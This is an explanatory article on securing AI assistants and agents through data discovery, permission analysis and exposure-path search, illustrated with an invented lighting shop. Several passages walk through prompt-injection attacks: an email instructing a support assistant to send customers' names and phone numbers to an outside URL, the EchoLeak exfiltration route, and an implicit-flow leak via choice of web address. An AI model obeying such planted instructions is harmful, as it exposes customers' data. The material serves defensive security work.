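# Finding data leaks, prompt-injection exposure and excess permissions in AI systems

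## What it means to secure AI through data and identities

Companies increasingly connect AI systems to their own documents, mailboxes and databases, and let those systems take actions there. One approach to securing these systems focuses on the data the model can read, the text that reaches it from outside, and the accounts through which it acts. The reasoning is that any model may make mistakes or be tricked, and the damage then depends on what it can reach. Discovery tools support this approach by inventorying a company's data, accounts and AI systems and reporting where they are exposed. They do not change the model itself. A tool might report that an assistant can open a folder of payroll files, or that an account from a project that ended long ago can still delete a database. An administrator can then remove the access.

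In this field, sensitive data means data whose disclosure would cause harm or break a rule, such as personal records or trade secrets. It also includes secrets in the technical sense, meaning passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to whoever holds them.

### How an assistant reaches company data

A language model on its own has only what it learned in training. To answer a question about a company's affairs, it needs the relevant documents, which it usually gets through retrieval. Software searches the company's files and adds what it finds to the user's question. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, Outlook and similar programs, is a typical example. According to Microsoft, when a user types a prompt, Copilot searches for related material through Microsoft Graph, the common interface to the company's stored content. Microsoft states that this material can come from documents,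 emails, calendars, chats and meetings. Copilot adds it to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding, and sends the result to the language model. The model's answer then appears in the program. The user never sees the expanded prompt, according to TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns*.

Connectors extend this reach to other companies' software. Many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes MCP as a consistent way for AI systems to find and use outside tools, data sources and services. MCP relies on OAuth, a standard that lets one program give another a token for limited access, so nobody has to share a password.

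An agent is an AI system that can call tools and take actions as well as produce text. Microsoft lists four components: a model that makes the decisions, a loop that feeds each result back to the model until the agent reaches its goal or a stopping point, a memory, and the tools.

Agents commonly get access to data in one of two ways. With delegated access, an agent acts for a signed-in user and has that user's rights. Copilot works this way, so it cannot retrieve a file that the user could not open. This limit gives less protection in a company where old folders are open to all staff, because an assistant searches places where no employee would have thought to look. Alternatively, an agent can have its own account, to which an administrator grants rights directly. Microsoft describes agents of this kind monitoring network logs or managing servers in the background, with no user present.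 Anyone who can influence such an agent, including an outsider who sends it a message, may be able to do anything its account allows.

### Leakage, injection and excess permissions

Leakage happens when sensitive data reaches someone who should not have it, and this can happen in several ways in an AI system. An employee may paste a customer list into an outside chatbot. An answer may quote a salary file that someone shared too widely. A tool call may send a home address to another company's server. Logs also keep copies of data. Copilot, for example, stores each prompt and response in the user's chat history, which the user can delete. A model trained on confidential records may also reproduce parts of them later. Microsoft states that it does not train its foundation models on Copilot prompts, responses or data from Microsoft Graph, but a company that trains a model on its own records still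 faces this risk.

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack in which a web form's input ends up running as a database command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that a language model receives its operator's instructions and the content it is working on as one sequence of tokens, and cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. Indirect prompt injection exploits this by planting instructions in a web page, email or document that the system will read. Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something forbidden. He argues that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, even though it puts their own and their users' data at risk. A system is exposed to prompt injection if text from outsiders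 can reach it, even if no one has tried an attack yet.

The third problem is over-privileged non-human identities. A non-human identity is an account or credential that software uses, and it is over-privileged if it holds permissions its task doesn't require. What matters is its effective permissions, meaning what it can do once all its roles, groups, grants and denials are combined. Often, no single settings page shows them.

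### The accounts that software uses, and their usual faults

According to Rapid7, a security vendor, a program using a non-human identity presents a credential to another system, which checks that the credential is valid (authentication). A policy then determines what the program may do (authorization), and the program reads a record or makes a change. *Safeguarding non-human identities* (Olivier, 2025) includes service accounts, API keys, access tokens, SSH keys and roles in this category. Usually the account and its credential are separate, so a company can replace a leaked key and keep the account. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, identifies exceptions, including storage access keys and some API keys, where the string of characters is itself the identity and carries the permissions.

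Older kinds of account suit agents poorly. An application account is designed for a stable service with a known owner, but an agent may exist for only minutes, and an automated workflow may create and destroy agents thousands of times a day. Microsoft therefore offers a separate agent identity and refuses to grant agents certain permissions, such as full control of every user account. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites an analysis that counted 144 non-human identities for every human one. It also points out that a certificate can prove that a trusted process is connecting but cannot guarantee what the process will do next. An agent with a valid certificate may therefore still follow instructions in a hostile email it has just read.

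OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its rankings of web security risks, published a Top 10 for non-human identities in 2025. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber goes through the entries, which in brief are:

1. Improper offboarding: an account stays active after its purpose has ended or its owner has left.
2. Secret leakage: keys and tokens turn up in places such as source code and configuration files.
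3. Vulnerable third-party identities: an outside extension or service holds credentials to the company's systems, and an attacker takes it over.
4. Insecure authentication: the account logs in by an obsolete or weak method.
5. Over-privileged identities: the account can do more than its task requires.
6. Insecure cloud deployment: the systems that build and release software rely on fixed credentials that an attacker can steal.
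7. Long-lived secrets: a key has no expiry date, or a very distant one.
8. Poor environment isolation: one identity works in both test and live systems.
9. Reuse: several applications share an identity, so one theft affects them all.
10. Human use: people do manual work through a program's account, which muddles the record of who did what.

The order comes from expert judgment. Skverer (2025), in *Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10*, reports that contributors from Astrix Security, Palo Alto, Torch Security, Snyk and Orca scored each risk on how easily an attacker could exploit it, its worst-case impact, how common it is and how hard it is to spot. They drew on breach data, industry reports and their own experience. All five firms sell security products, and worst-case impact is a poor guide to average losses, so the list is more useful for identifying faults than for estimating the losses they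 cause.

In its top entry, improper offboarding, OWASP distinguishes stale accounts, whose service has shut down, from orphaned accounts, whose owner left without a successor. A revision on the code-hosting site GitHub, *Expand Improper Offboarding to cover Stale scenarios* (2025), adds the case of a departing employee who never owned the account but saw its credentials. OWASP rates improper offboarding as hard to detect because current methods depend on incomplete information that takes a long time to compile.

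Excess permissions are also hard to define for AI agents. The standard remedy is least privilege, under which an account holds only the permissions its task needs. A developer can list these in advance for a program that does the same thing every night, but an agent chooses its own steps. Booth and colleagues ask how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict the required actions. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources, and whether a user who may see each source may see the combination. NIST's cybersecurity center was still soliciting comments on the project in November 2026, on a page titled *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), where "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence," the page's term for AI.

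### The lethal trifecta

An invented company, Harrow Lamps, illustrates how the three problems can combine. It sells lighting online. Its support assistant reads every email sent to the help address, looks up the sender's orders in the customer database, and drafts a reply for an employee to check. The assistant searches the database through a service account, support-bot, and can also send web requests to look up parcels on carriers' sites. The developer who created support-bot was in a hurry and gave it read and write access to the whole database, although the assistant only needs to read names and orders. The account has three of OWASP's ten faults, because it has more access than it needs, its developer has left without handing it over, and its key never expires.

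Suppose an email arrives that begins with a complaint about a broken lamp. Further down, it contains instructions for the assistant to look up the hundred most recent customers and open a web address with their names and phone numbers added to the end. If the assistant complies, the sender can read the data in the log of the server at that address. The attacker doesn't need a password, and no employee has to click on anything. Each step uses access that Harrow Lamps granted on purpose or forgot to remove.

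Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can steal data through an agent that has all three, and removing any one of them prevents this. External communication is usually the easiest to restrict without making the assistant useless, but data can leave in many ways. An image that a mail program loads automatically, or a link that an employee clicks, can carry data out just as a direct web request can. Researchers used disguised links and images of this sort in EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) treats the attack as another instance of the trifecta.

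This is why it makes little sense to examine data, incoming text and accounts separately. A review of the customer database alone could miss that an assistant can search it, and that strangers can get text to that assistant through its web access. Together these form an exposure path, a chain of access through which outside text could leak sensitive data or trigger a harmful action. The trifecta concerns only theft, but an exposure path also covers harmful actions. Because support-bot can write to the database, a planted instruction could make it delete orders even if it had no way to send data out.

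How much a complete path matters depends partly on how often models obey planted text, which has changed since 2025. Willison's collection *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* follows the change. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that none of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three of its models in the automatic mode of its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic had commissioned the test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any such mode could stop a malicious software package that posed as an ordinary step in running a project's tests. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached users in June 2026, instead limits outgoing requests by fixed rules, and OpenAI says injected text may still affect the answers. Discovery tools are closer to Lockdown Mode, because a missing permission blocks an action whether or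 not the model has been fooled.

### The product categories

Many product labels overlap because vendors started from different parts of these problems. Data loss prevention (DLP), the oldest category, inspects data in use or in motion, such as an email attachment or an upload, and blocks or logs the transfer. Cloud infrastructure entitlement management developed alongside the public cloud, where a company may have thousands of roles and grants. It works out effective permissions and looks for excessive ones.

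Data security posture management (DSPM) finds and classifies stored data and shows who or what can reach it. IBM's *What is data security posture management (DSPM)?* traces the category to a 2022 report by the research firm Gartner. IBM, which sells a DSPM product, contrasts it with cloud posture management, which looks for faults in infrastructure such as virtual machines. One main target of DSPM is shadow data, which is data copied to places the security team does not monitor, such as a test database full of real customer records. Demand for AI training data has increased this copying.

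Posture management for AI extends the inventory to models, agents and their connectors. Agent access management is a still newer label. Patel (2026), in *Agent Access Management (AAM)*, argues that identity controls alone can describe an agent but cannot determine what sensitive data it puts at risk, and proposes combining DSPM with access governance and monitoring of data use. The argument fits Harrow Lamps well. An entitlement tool might report support-bot's needless write access, and a DSPM product might report the phone numbers it can reach. Neither finding would show that strangers can email the assistant. It is a separate question whether combined products would deliver what the argument promises, and the market is still fragmented. Otsuka and colleagues found no single product that covers an agent's enrollment, its authorization while running and accountability for its behavior.

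### Measuring a tool's accuracy

Claims about these products rest on a few measures that are easy to confuse. Suppose Harrow Lamps runs a tool over 10,000 stored files, of which 200 contain sensitive data, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive files | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless files | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 258 | 9,742 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 160 of 258 (62%). Recall is the share of real cases that the tool finds, 160 of 200 (80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the tool flags, 98 of 9,800 (1%).

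A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1% false-positive rate even though more than a third of the alerts are false alarms. The first figure is a share of harmless files and the second is a share of alerts, and harmless files far outnumber sensitive ones. Plain accuracy, the share of all files that the tool sorts correctly, is even less informative. It is 98.6% here, but a tool that never flagged anything would score 98%. Harrow Lamps could estimate precision by checking the 258 alerts. Recall is harder to estimate because the 40 missed files are among the 9,742 that produced no alert, and someone would have to read a large sample of those.

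## How the discovery tools work, step by step

Most discovery tools list what a company has, classify the data, work out which accounts can reach it, and rank the problems they find, in roughly that order. Some newer ones also search for exposure paths through AI agents. Microsoft Purview and Cartography, which both have public technical documentation, illustrate much of this process. Purview is a commercial suite that includes data security posture management (DSPM) and data loss prevention (DLP). Cartography is an open-source program that loads a company's cloud accounts and permissions into a graph, where each asset is a node and each relationship is an edge.

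Suppose Harrow Lamps, the invented lighting shop, runs a scan. It keeps its customer database and support assistant in a public cloud and its mail and documents in Microsoft 365.

### Taking inventory

An administrator gives the tool a read-only account on each service. The tool then calls the services' programming interfaces (APIs) to list databases, storage folders, mailboxes, users and roles. According to IBM, DSPM products are usually agentless, so nobody has to install software on every machine. A tool can read a snapshot (a frozen copy) of a live database to avoid slowing it.

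At Harrow Lamps, this finds the customer database and a forgotten folder of payroll exports. It finds nothing in services the administrator didn't connect, and it can miss resources even in connected ones. Plerion, a cloud security vendor, warns in its documentation that a resource may be missing from its inventory because the product doesn't evaluate that type yet. A missing entry is therefore not evidence that outsiders can't access the resource.

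Agents are harder to list than databases because developers build them in many places. Some developers use a cloud provider's agent platform, which keeps its own records. Palo Alto Networks' *Agent Discovery* describes collecting the models, tools and knowledge bases of agents on Amazon's Bedrock platform, but lists as a limitation that it has no information about when Azure agents run. Microsoft Purview's inventory page shows only AI apps and agents active in the last 30 days. An agent idle for two months would drop off that page even if its account still worked. Stale accounts like this are part of the top entry in OWASP's list.

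Other developers write an agent themselves and package it in a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Harrow Lamps built its support assistant this way. *AIBOM Configuration* explains how Cartography imports reports from a Cisco scanner that searches such images for agents, models, prompts and tools. According to Cisco, the scanner works mainly by static analysis of Python code, meaning that it reads the code without running it. Cartography then connects each component to its image, and the image to the containers running it. Cartography's documentation is inconsistent about how it flags reports that match no known image. *AIBOM Configuration* describes importing them with a warning mark, while *AIBOM Schema* describes stopping the import with an error.

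Developers can also start an agent without registering it anywhere. *Securing the AI supply chain on GKE* (Messenger, 2026) describes a Google tool for this case. It watches the control interface of a Kubernetes cluster, a system that runs many containers, and detects AI components as they appear. The tool needs no special privileges, which helps because companies are often reluctant to give a scanner deep access to live machines.

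None of these methods covers an agent on an employee's laptop. Agent Scan, a tool from the security vendor Snyk, looks for the settings files of well-known agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, and lists the MCP servers and add-on skills it finds there. It can miss a program that keeps its settings somewhere else. Agent Scan must start a local server to retrieve the descriptions of its tools, and it does so with the command in the settings file, so a malicious command would run during the scan. Snyk recommends using a sandbox for untrusted files, and by default the tool prompts the user for consent before starting each server.

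Sign-in records show which outside applications employees have opened with a company account, and network records show visits to chatbot sites. buckleyPLANET's *Purview DLP Isn’t Just Watching Copilot Anymore* (2026) describes how companies use another Microsoft product, Defender for Cloud Apps, to discover AI services that staff use without approval. But if someone at Harrow Lamps pastes a customer list into a personal chatbot account on a home computer, no company log records it.

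### Classifying the data

Next, the tool determines which stored items are sensitive. Reading everything is slow and expensive, so many tools read a sample. Sampling works well for a database column that holds a phone number in every row, but poorly for rare items. Suppose Harrow Lamps has 200,000 free-text order notes, and 500 of them (one in 400) contain a card number that a customer dictated over the phone. A random sample of 200 notes would miss all 500 about 61% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would still miss them about 8% of the time.

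For data with a fixed format, the usual method is a regular expression, a pattern such as "sixteen digits, perhaps with spaces". Many identifiers also contain a checksum, which lets software reject most numbers that merely have the right length. Microsoft's *Credit card number* documents the Purview rule for payment cards, which requires 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn check. This check doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The digits must then add up to a multiple of 10. Here it is for an invented number, 4000 1234 5678 9017:

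| | | | | | | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| After the rule | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 7 |

The second row adds up to 60, so the number passes. If the last digit were 8, the total would be 61 and the number would fail.

One random number in ten passes the check by chance, which could mean many false matches for a company that handles thousands of parcel numbers. The Purview rule therefore also uses the surrounding text. It assigns a confidence of 85 if a keyword or an expiry date appears within 300 characters of the number, and 65 if neither does. The keywords include "visa" and "security code", but also "reference number" and "en route". "En route" was probably included because enRoute was once a card brand. A message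 from Harrow Lamps that a parcel is en route could produce a high-confidence card alert if the parcel number looked like a card number and passed the check.

Tools can also search for words in a dictionary, which is a list of terms such as diagnoses or project code names. With exact matching, the company supplies fingerprints of its real records, and the tool flags only text that matches one of them. This greatly reduces false alarms but finds only data the company has already listed. People's names have no fixed format, so tools find them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model uses context to label words as names, places and so on.

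Microsoft Presidio, an open-source detection kit, combines patterns with a model of this kind. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) points out that Presidio's confidence scores are heuristic weights, not probabilities. A pattern match scores 0.85 or 1.0 depending on its checksum, and a score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of such matches are correct. Names inside web addresses, such as "john-smith", are hard to detect because there is no sentence around them.

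Language models can classify text by its meaning. Microsoft Purview has a search agent, still in preview, that takes a request in ordinary language and uses no keywords or predefined data types. It searches the content of files and messages but not their metadata. In Microsoft's example, it can find files with financial information but cannot narrow them to those a certain user shared outside the company. The agent also gives each result a risk level, which reflects how closely the content matches the request, not how much harm a leak would do.

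### Working out who can reach it

To calculate an account's effective permissions, a tool has to collect every rule that affects the account and combine them as the cloud provider would. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is a typical case. Policies attached to an account grant permissions, and some resources, such as storage folders, have policies of their own. Within one AWS account, AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* takes the union of the two, so a grant in either place is enough. Limits work the other way. A permissions boundary caps what an account can do, and organization-wide policies cap everyone in the company. For a resource without its own policy, the result is:

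```
effective permissions =
    (grants to the account ∩ boundary ∩ organization-wide limits)
    − explicit denials
```

An action must appear in all the sets joined by ∩, and AWS lets an explicit denial override any grant.

Grants can also arrive indirectly. An account may belong to a group that belongs to another group, or may be able to assume a role, which means temporarily taking on that role's permissions. *TAC* (2023) models this as a graph in which permissions pass along edges from groups and roles to the accounts that can use them. A program copies permissions along every enabled edge and repeats this until nothing changes. For Harrow Lamps's service account, support-bot, the scan finds these rules:

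| Rule | Effect on support-bot |
|---|---|
| Direct grant | Can read and write the customer database |
| Membership of a group inside the group "all-services" | Can read product photos |
| Right to assume the role "reports" | Can read and delete payroll exports |
| Organization-wide denial | Cannot delete payroll exports |

The account can therefore read and write the customer database and read the photos and payroll exports, but its settings page shows only the direct grant. *Scalable Privilege Analysis for Multi-Cloud Big Data Platforms* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a developer who should see only test data can assume a developer role that leads to a "power user" role and then to the production database. *SkyEye* (2025) reports that tools that evaluate each identity separately miss such chains, and names several widely used AWS tools with this fault.

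Applications that use OAuth need a different calculation. With delegated access, an application can do only what both it and the user are permitted to do. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an application that an administrator has allowed to update every user's profile. An ordinary employee who opens it still cannot edit a colleague's profile. For an application with its own account, the same scope covers the whole company. A tool that reports only the scope's name would treat these two cases alike. Administrators cannot always choose delegated access. The connector agents that bring outside content into Microsoft Graph run as background services, and Microsoft does not support delegated permissions for them.

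Real products simplify the calculation. According to Cartography's *Permissions Mapping*, computing and storing every permission is infeasible, so the program draws edges only for the permissions listed in a configuration file. The default file covers some common cases, such as reading AWS storage. If nobody adds an entry for writing to a database, support-bot's write access does not appear in the graph. Check Point's *Entitlement Map* can instead show access that a denial has already blocked, because it does not support deny assignments in Azure, Microsoft's cloud.

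To find excess permissions, a tool also needs a list of the permissions the account's task requires. Cloud settings don't record this, so tools usually estimate it from logs of the permissions the account has used, a method tested in a later section.

### Searching for exposure paths

A list of permissions still doesn't show whether an outsider could exploit them through an agent. Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes a method for checking this, developed by Invariant Labs, which Snyk had acquired. The software builds a graph of the orders in which an agent could use its tools, then finds and scores the dangerous sequences. It uses three labels for tools: "untrusted content" for those that read text outsiders can write, "private data" for those that read sensitive information, and "public sink" for those that can send information out. Snyk Labs applied these labels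 to a coding agent that could read support tickets submitted by anyone, open files on the developer's computer and make web requests, which together make up Willison's lethal trifecta.

The graph for Harrow Lamps has eight nodes: an outside sender, the help mailbox, the support assistant, its web tool, support-bot, the reports role, the customer database and the payroll exports. A "text" edge means text can pass from one node to the next, and an "access" edge means one node can use or reach another.

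| From | To | Kind of edge |
|---|---|---|
| Outside sender | Help mailbox | Text |
| Help mailbox | Support assistant | Text |
| Web tool | Support assistant | Text |
| Support assistant | Web tool | Access |
| Support assistant | support-bot | Access |
| support-bot | Customer database | Access (read and write) |
| support-bot | Reports role | Access |
| Reports role | Payroll exports | Access (read) |

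The outside sender and the web tool are untrusted sources, since either can bring in planted instructions. The database and the payroll exports are sensitive. The web tool is also the only outbound channel, because the graph leaves out the draft replies that an employee checks. A simple version of the search looks like this:

```
reach(start, kind):
    found = {start}
    queue = [start]
    while queue is not empty:
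        node = remove the first item from queue
        for each edge of this kind from node to next:
            if next is not in found:
                add next to found and to queue
    return found

find_paths(graph):
    for each agent in graph:
        sources = untrusted nodes s with agent in reach(s, "text")
        within  = reach(agent, "access")
        stores  = sensitive nodes in within
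        exits   = outbound nodes in within
        targets = nodes in within that the agent could change
        report each (source, store, exit) as possible theft
        report each (source, target) as a possible harmful action
```

For the support assistant, the search finds two sources, two sensitive stores and one exit. This gives 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 theft paths. One of them is the broken-lamp email from the previous section. The assistant could also change one target, the customer database, so the search reports two paths to a harmful action, one from each source.

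The search tracks untrusted text and sensitive data separately. *ACaM* (2026), which describes a tool that analyzes agents' code, explains why a single label would not be enough. Security software has traditionally ranked data from public to secret and given any mixture the rank of its most secret part. A hostile email is public, so when it is mixed with customer records, the result is labeled secret and the label does not show that an outsider wrote part of it.

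The pseudocode examines one agent at a time, so it would miss a theft in which one agent reads the data and passes it to another that sends it out. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extends the graph to cover such cases. In one example, a research agent searches the web and can hand its work to a second agent, which sends email and shares a memory with the first. The graph includes the handoff, the shared memory and the rule that a person must approve each email. The researchers ran the software on 5,399 agent programs and found 238 routes by which text in a prompt could reach a risky tool.

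Such a search has to overestimate what can happen. Nobody can tell from the code which tool a model will choose, so Wang and colleagues include every choice the program permits. Each reported path therefore needs checking. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) makes the same point about sensitive operations in an agent's code. Finding one shows that the capability exists, but not that the agent controls it or that an attacker could exploit it. At Harrow Lamps, the assistant writes its own database queries but has no tool for switching roles. The two theft paths through the payroll exports are therefore false alarms for prompt injection, although anyone who stole support-bot's key could still read the files.

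Some questions cannot be answered from the graph's structure. For example, if one agent places sensitive text among another's standing instructions, the edge between them looks the same as any other. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to read the messages agents pass to each other and classify them as data or instructions. The language model can misclassify a message, so this check brings back some uncertainty.

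### Ranking the findings and repairing them

A scan of even a small company can produce more findings than its staff can fix, so tools attach a risk score to each one. A typical score is a weighted sum. Suppose a tool rates each finding from 0 to 1 on how sensitive the data is, how exposed it is to outsiders, and how excessive the permissions are. It compares the theft path through the customer database with a payroll folder that every employee can open:

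| | Customer database path | Open payroll folder |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Exposure to outsiders | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Excess permissions | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score with weights 50, 30 and 20 | 70 | 74 |
| Score with weights 30, 50 and 20 | 78 | 58 |

The payroll folder ranks first under one set of weights, and the database path ranks first under the other. The data does not determine which weights are right. Adding the ratings is also an odd way to score the lethal trifecta, because a finding can score highly even if one of the three necessary parts is missing. Multiplying them would give such a finding a score of zero, but that is only safe if the inventory is complete.

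Scores also depend on how a tool gathers its evidence. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of a tool that rates MCP servers from 0 to 100, either by reading their code or by running them and watching what they do. On a set of deliberately vulnerable servers, scores from running the servers were on average 36.2 points higher than scores from reading their code. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

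The graph gives a firmer basis for choosing repairs, because an administrator can remove an edge and run the search again. For Harrow Lamps the results are as follows:

| Change | Theft paths left | Harmful-action paths left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 2 |
| Remove support-bot's right to assume the reports role | 2 | 2 |
| Remove its permission to write to the database | 4 | 0 |
| Stop the assistant from reading the mailbox | 2 | 1 |
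| Withdraw the web tool | 0 | 1 |
| Limit the web tool to carriers' sites | 0 | 2 |
| Limit the web tool and remove the write permission | 0 | 0 |

Closing the mailbox would make the assistant useless and still leave it exposed to planted text on web pages. The setup in the last row still lets the assistant read orders and look up parcels, which is all it needs to do. A hostile email could still reach it, but could not make it leak sensitive data or change records. This assumes that an attacker cannot retrieve data through a carrier's site and that the graph has no missing edges. If the assistant also had a forgotten connector to a chat service, the true number of theft paths would not be zero.

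Some products can fix the problems they find. Purview can remove public sharing links, revoke permissions or apply DLP policies. Microsoft also lets AI agents do this under an administrator's guidance, with a record of each action.

### Posture scanning and runtime monitoring

The steps so far are posture scanning, which examines settings and code to find out what could happen. According to Plerion's documentation, for example, its product evaluates the access a company has granted, whether or not anyone has ever used it. Runtime monitoring examines activity as people and agents work.

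A posture scan could warn Harrow Lamps about the exposure path before any hostile email arrived. A runtime monitor would detect nothing unusual until the assistant looked up a hundred customers and called an unfamiliar web address. If the monitor sat between the assistant and the internet, it could block the request. Otherwise, it could only record the theft. But a posture scan can be out of date the same day. *SkyEye* notes that companies sometimes raise an account's permissions temporarily, for example while they release new software, and a scan before or after that period would miss the extra permissions.

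Some faults also depend on the order of events. In an example from *Agents as Software* (2026), an agent has a valid order number and refund amount, but should not be able to issue the refund until the customer has returned the goods. Static analysis can flag that the program permits an early refund, but only a check during the run can establish whether the goods have come back in a particular case.

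Running a program in a test environment falls between the two approaches. In the experiment with vulnerable MCP servers, reading the code revealed problems in both servers written in Python but in none of the seven written in JavaScript, a language the tool could not yet analyze properly. Running the servers revealed problems in all nine. The sample is small, but it shows that a tool can miss problems in vulnerable code when it doesn't fully support the language.

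Purview does both kinds of work, and its runtime coverage depends heavily on settings. According to buckleyPLANET, its DLP rules can block a sensitive prompt before Copilot processes it. For AI apps other than Copilot, Microsoft records the text of prompts and responses only if an administrator turns on content capture. One of Purview's ready-made policies, which detects sensitive information sent to AI services over the network, leaves content capture off. An investigator would then see that an employee had sent something sensitive but could not read it.

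Coverage also varies by type of agent. Microsoft's *Map Purview capabilities to agent types* lists full information protection for Microsoft 365 Copilot agents, only data classification for Security Copilot agents, and no information protection for agents in Anthropic's Claude Enterprise, although Purview still audits those. For agents in Agent 365, a Microsoft system for running custom agents, auditing and classification start automatically, but DLP applies only after an administrator adds the agent to a policy. Microsoft says the most common gap is assuming that existing policies cover new agents, and warns that an agent can work for months with no policy coverage and no alert.

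## What security theory says can and cannot be detected

A vendor can close some gaps in a discovery tool by supporting another programming language or type of agent. Other limits apply to any such tool, however well made. Researchers identified many of them in the 1970s and 1980s, when users of shared computers first needed protection from one another.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

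Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed least privilege among eight design principles for secure systems. Granting only the permissions a task needs limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege. They also explained that faults in access control go unnoticed for so long because normal use rarely exercises improper access paths. For example, Harrow Lamps's support-bot account has a needless permission to write to the customer database. An employee would complain if the support assistant failed because it lacked a permission, but the extra permission causes no complaint, so someone has to look for it.

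A scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that a system is secure. Saltzer and Schroeder call preventing all unauthorized use a negative requirement. Proving that a system meets this requirement is hard because the proof has to cover every possible threat.

Least privilege also cannot stop an account from misusing the permissions it needs. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own license to write in the directory, and could not specify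 which one it was using.

An AI agent that obeys a planted instruction is a confused deputy in the same sense. The stranger who emails Harrow Lamps has no right to read the customer database, but support-bot does, and the assistant uses that right on the stranger's behalf. *GreyZone* (2026) similarly describes prompt injection as content that lacks the authority to give instructions but can misdirect an agent's legitimate capabilities. Every access check passes during such a theft. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) states that a valid credential does not in itself establish which actions are authorized.

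Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants access to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not give it one for that file. Harrow Lamps could do something similar by verifying each sender and giving the assistant a token for only that customer's orders. A request for a hundred other customers' orders would then fail.

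Capabilities work less well when one agent needs several at once. The compiler's code kept the user's file name separate from its own instructions, but *Twin Agent* (2026) points out that an agent without defenses chooses each action using its whole context. Untrusted text can therefore influence how the agent uses any capability it holds.

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, measured how much restricting an agent's functions reduces successful prompt injection. The experiment used seL4, a small operating-system kernel that grants all access through capabilities, and AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants attackers' instructions in the data an agent reads. Attacks succeeded in 358 of 747 runs (48%) when the agent had every function available, and in 52 (7%) when it had only the functions its task needed. All 52 used functions that the task required, and about half sent money to the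 attacker through the function for paying bills. Seven percent is close to a best case, because Alhindi took each list of permissions from the benchmark's solution to the task. A real administrator would have to grant permissions before knowing what the user will ask.

### Labels and noninterference

Information-flow control restricts where data can go after a program has read it. In Denning (1976), *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, every stored item has a label, a rule gives the label for any combination of items, and a relation defines which labels may flow to which. Writing ⊕ for "combined with" and → for "may flow to", a program may compute a value from items *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and store it in *b* only if:

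```
label(a₁) ⊕ label(a₂) ⊕ … ⊕ label(aₙ) → label(b)
```

A label can be a set of properties, such as "medical" and "financial". Combining two labels gives a label with every property in either, and a file may receive the combined information only if its own label includes all of those properties. Denning also requires that if information may flow from label A to label B and from B to C, it may flow from A to C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is, so software can check one step at a time.

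Information can also flow without anyone copying it. Suppose *b* is 1, and a program sets it to 0 only if *a* is 0. Anyone who later reads *b* learns whether *a* was 0, even if the program never changed *b*. Denning calls this an implicit flow. An attacker could use an implicit flow at Harrow Lamps by telling the assistant to open one web address if a certain customer has spent more than $1,000, and another if not. Neither address contains customer data, so a DLP tool that searches for patterns would find no match.

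Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined the goal more directly. One group of users is noninterfering with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Formally, group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, for every sequence of commands *w*:

```
what u sees after w  =  what u sees after w with all of G's commands removed
```

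For theft, *G* could be the staff who enter customer records and *u* an outsider who runs a web server. For sabotage, *G* could be outsiders who send email and *u* an employee who reads the order database.

Noninterference is defined by comparing two runs of a system, but a log records only one. If the assistant opens a web address, you cannot tell from the log whether it would have opened the same address had the customer data been different. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* states more generally that simply outlawing certain behaviors cannot capture security properties. A runtime monitor can enforce noninterference by tracking labels, but it also has to block some harmless actions.

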